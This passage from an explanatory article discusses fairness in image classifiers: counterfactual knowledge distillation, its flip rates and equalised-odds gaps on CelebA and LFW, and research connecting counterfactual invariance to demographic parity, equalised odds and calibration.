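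A synthetic experiment supports their explanation more cleanly. The researchers used small pictures of everyday things, with random speckle as the sensitive attribute and a change in contrast as the correlated clue, so they could set exactly how often the two appeared together. As the correlation grew stronger, counterfactual pairing kept the flip rate low, but the gap widened. When speckle and contrast matched 80% of the time, counterfactual pairing had a flip rate of 2.1% and a gap of 33.2 points, compared with 17.9% and 27.5 points for ordinary training.

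### Training against both problems

The researchers' remedy is called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CKD. Knowledge distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. CKD works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to serve as the teacher. It uses the signs of sex, but depends less on hair length than a classifier trained with counterfactual pairing.
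2. For each training photograph and its edited version, average the teacher's internal representations of the two. This average is the target.
3. Train the student to give correct labels and to match the target on both versions. A further penalty discourages differences between the student's own representations of the two.

The student thus learns to treat the two versions alike without the extra reliance on hair. CKD reduced the flip rate to 4.44% and the equalised-odds gap to 13.23 points on CelebA, and to 7.94% and 1.88 points on LFW. The CelebA gap was much larger, at 34.49 points, when the teacher was a classifier trained with counterfactual pairing.

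The gains had a cost. Accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.53% to 93.08%, which means about 55% more errors.

Hair length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. CKD's answers changed on 10.9% of the photographs with edited hair, about 30% less often than the ordinary classifier's, but the equalised-odds gap fell by more than 70%. The student also depended less on hair than its teacher did, so it can't just have copied the teacher's reliance on it. Fringes and hats may have mattered too. Jung and colleagues found that the network trained with counterfactual pairing still carried information about both.

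CKD's advantage over other methods varied between the two collections:

| Training method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA equalised-odds gap | LFW flip rate | LFW equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
| MFD with edited photographs | 93.78 | 3.87 | 14.36 | 19.36 | 2.47 |
| CKD | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

Reweighting makes under-represented combinations, such as blond men, count more in training. MFD trains the network to represent women and men similarly. MFD with edited photographs did about as well as CKD on CelebA, but CKD had less than half as many flips on LFW.

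Jung and colleagues write that methods aimed at group gaps have little effect on flips. Their LFW results mostly support this, but on CelebA, reweighting alone nearly halved the flip rate. Apparently the two problems sometimes share a cause, and a developer who has no edited photographs can still make some progress on both.

### When invariance does guarantee equal treatment

Earlier work had suggested a closer connection. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, meaning that it gives each group a positive result equally often. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, showed that the matching group measure depends on how the data came to be skewed. They work through three cases:

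| Source of the skew | Example | Invariance is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded label | Police bias affects whose crimes end in prosecution, but not who commits them | Demographic parity |
| Selection that depends on the label | People who are ill, or better off, are more likely to have the lab tests that supply the data | Equalised odds |
| Selection that depends on the inputs | A bank has data only on its own customers, who differ in finances and social group | Calibration: a positive prediction is right equally often for each group |

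A photographic version of the second case shows why the measures differ. Suppose 80% of the women pictured on a website are smiling but only 50% of the men, because the site selects more strongly for smiles in pictures of women. An invariant tagger applies "smile" to 90% of smiling people and 10% of the others, whatever their gender. Women get the tag 74% of the time and men 50%, so demographic parity fails. Equalised odds holds because the tagger has the same error rates for women and men.

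These equivalences rest on three main assumptions:

- Nothing else in the causal diagram causes the sensitive attribute or shares a cause with it.
- Once the attribute is known, the only useful information about the label is in the part of the input that the attribute doesn't affect.
- No two causal effects happen to cancel out exactly.

Hair length breaks the first assumption if, as in Jung's diagram, it is correlated with sex but not caused by it. The edit then leaves hair length unchanged, even though it still carries information about the person's sex. Invariance guarantees equalised odds only if any such correlation runs through the true label, so that comparing people with the same label removes it. Here the label is whether someone is blond, and the correlation between sex and hair length doesn't run through that. Jung and colleagues think the assumption is more plausible for tables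 of data, where "sex" is an entry on a form, than for photographs, where it means a set of visible features that can change.

Anthis and Veitch checked their results on a set of income records, to which they added a simulated protected group and each type of skew in turn. In every case, the matching measure was within half a percentage point of zero for their invariant predictor, while the other two measures were 8 to 82 points from zero. This confirms the mathematics, but they built the data to fit the assumptions, so it doesn't show how often real data fit them.

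The reverse inference, from equal group rates to invariance, is even weaker. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) illustrates this with a predictor that scores people relative to their own group. A tagger like this might label the top 30% of women and the top 30% of men "attractive", so the rates are equal by design. But whether a particular woman in the top 30% would also have been in the top 30% as a man depends on how her score as a woman relates to the score she would have had as a man, and ordinary data contain only the first. Editing her photograph produces a second score, but that score depends on which man's face the editor chose as her counterpart.

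Equal rates aren't always the right goal either. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in the simplest causal diagram of the Berkeley case, with no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates for women and men. But a university could treat applicants alike within every department and still fail that test, because women and men tend to apply to different departments. A tester who let the setting of a photograph change along with the person's gender would run into the same problem. If the edited women appeared on skateboards less often than the men, a tagger that correctly identified the skateboards would fail the test.
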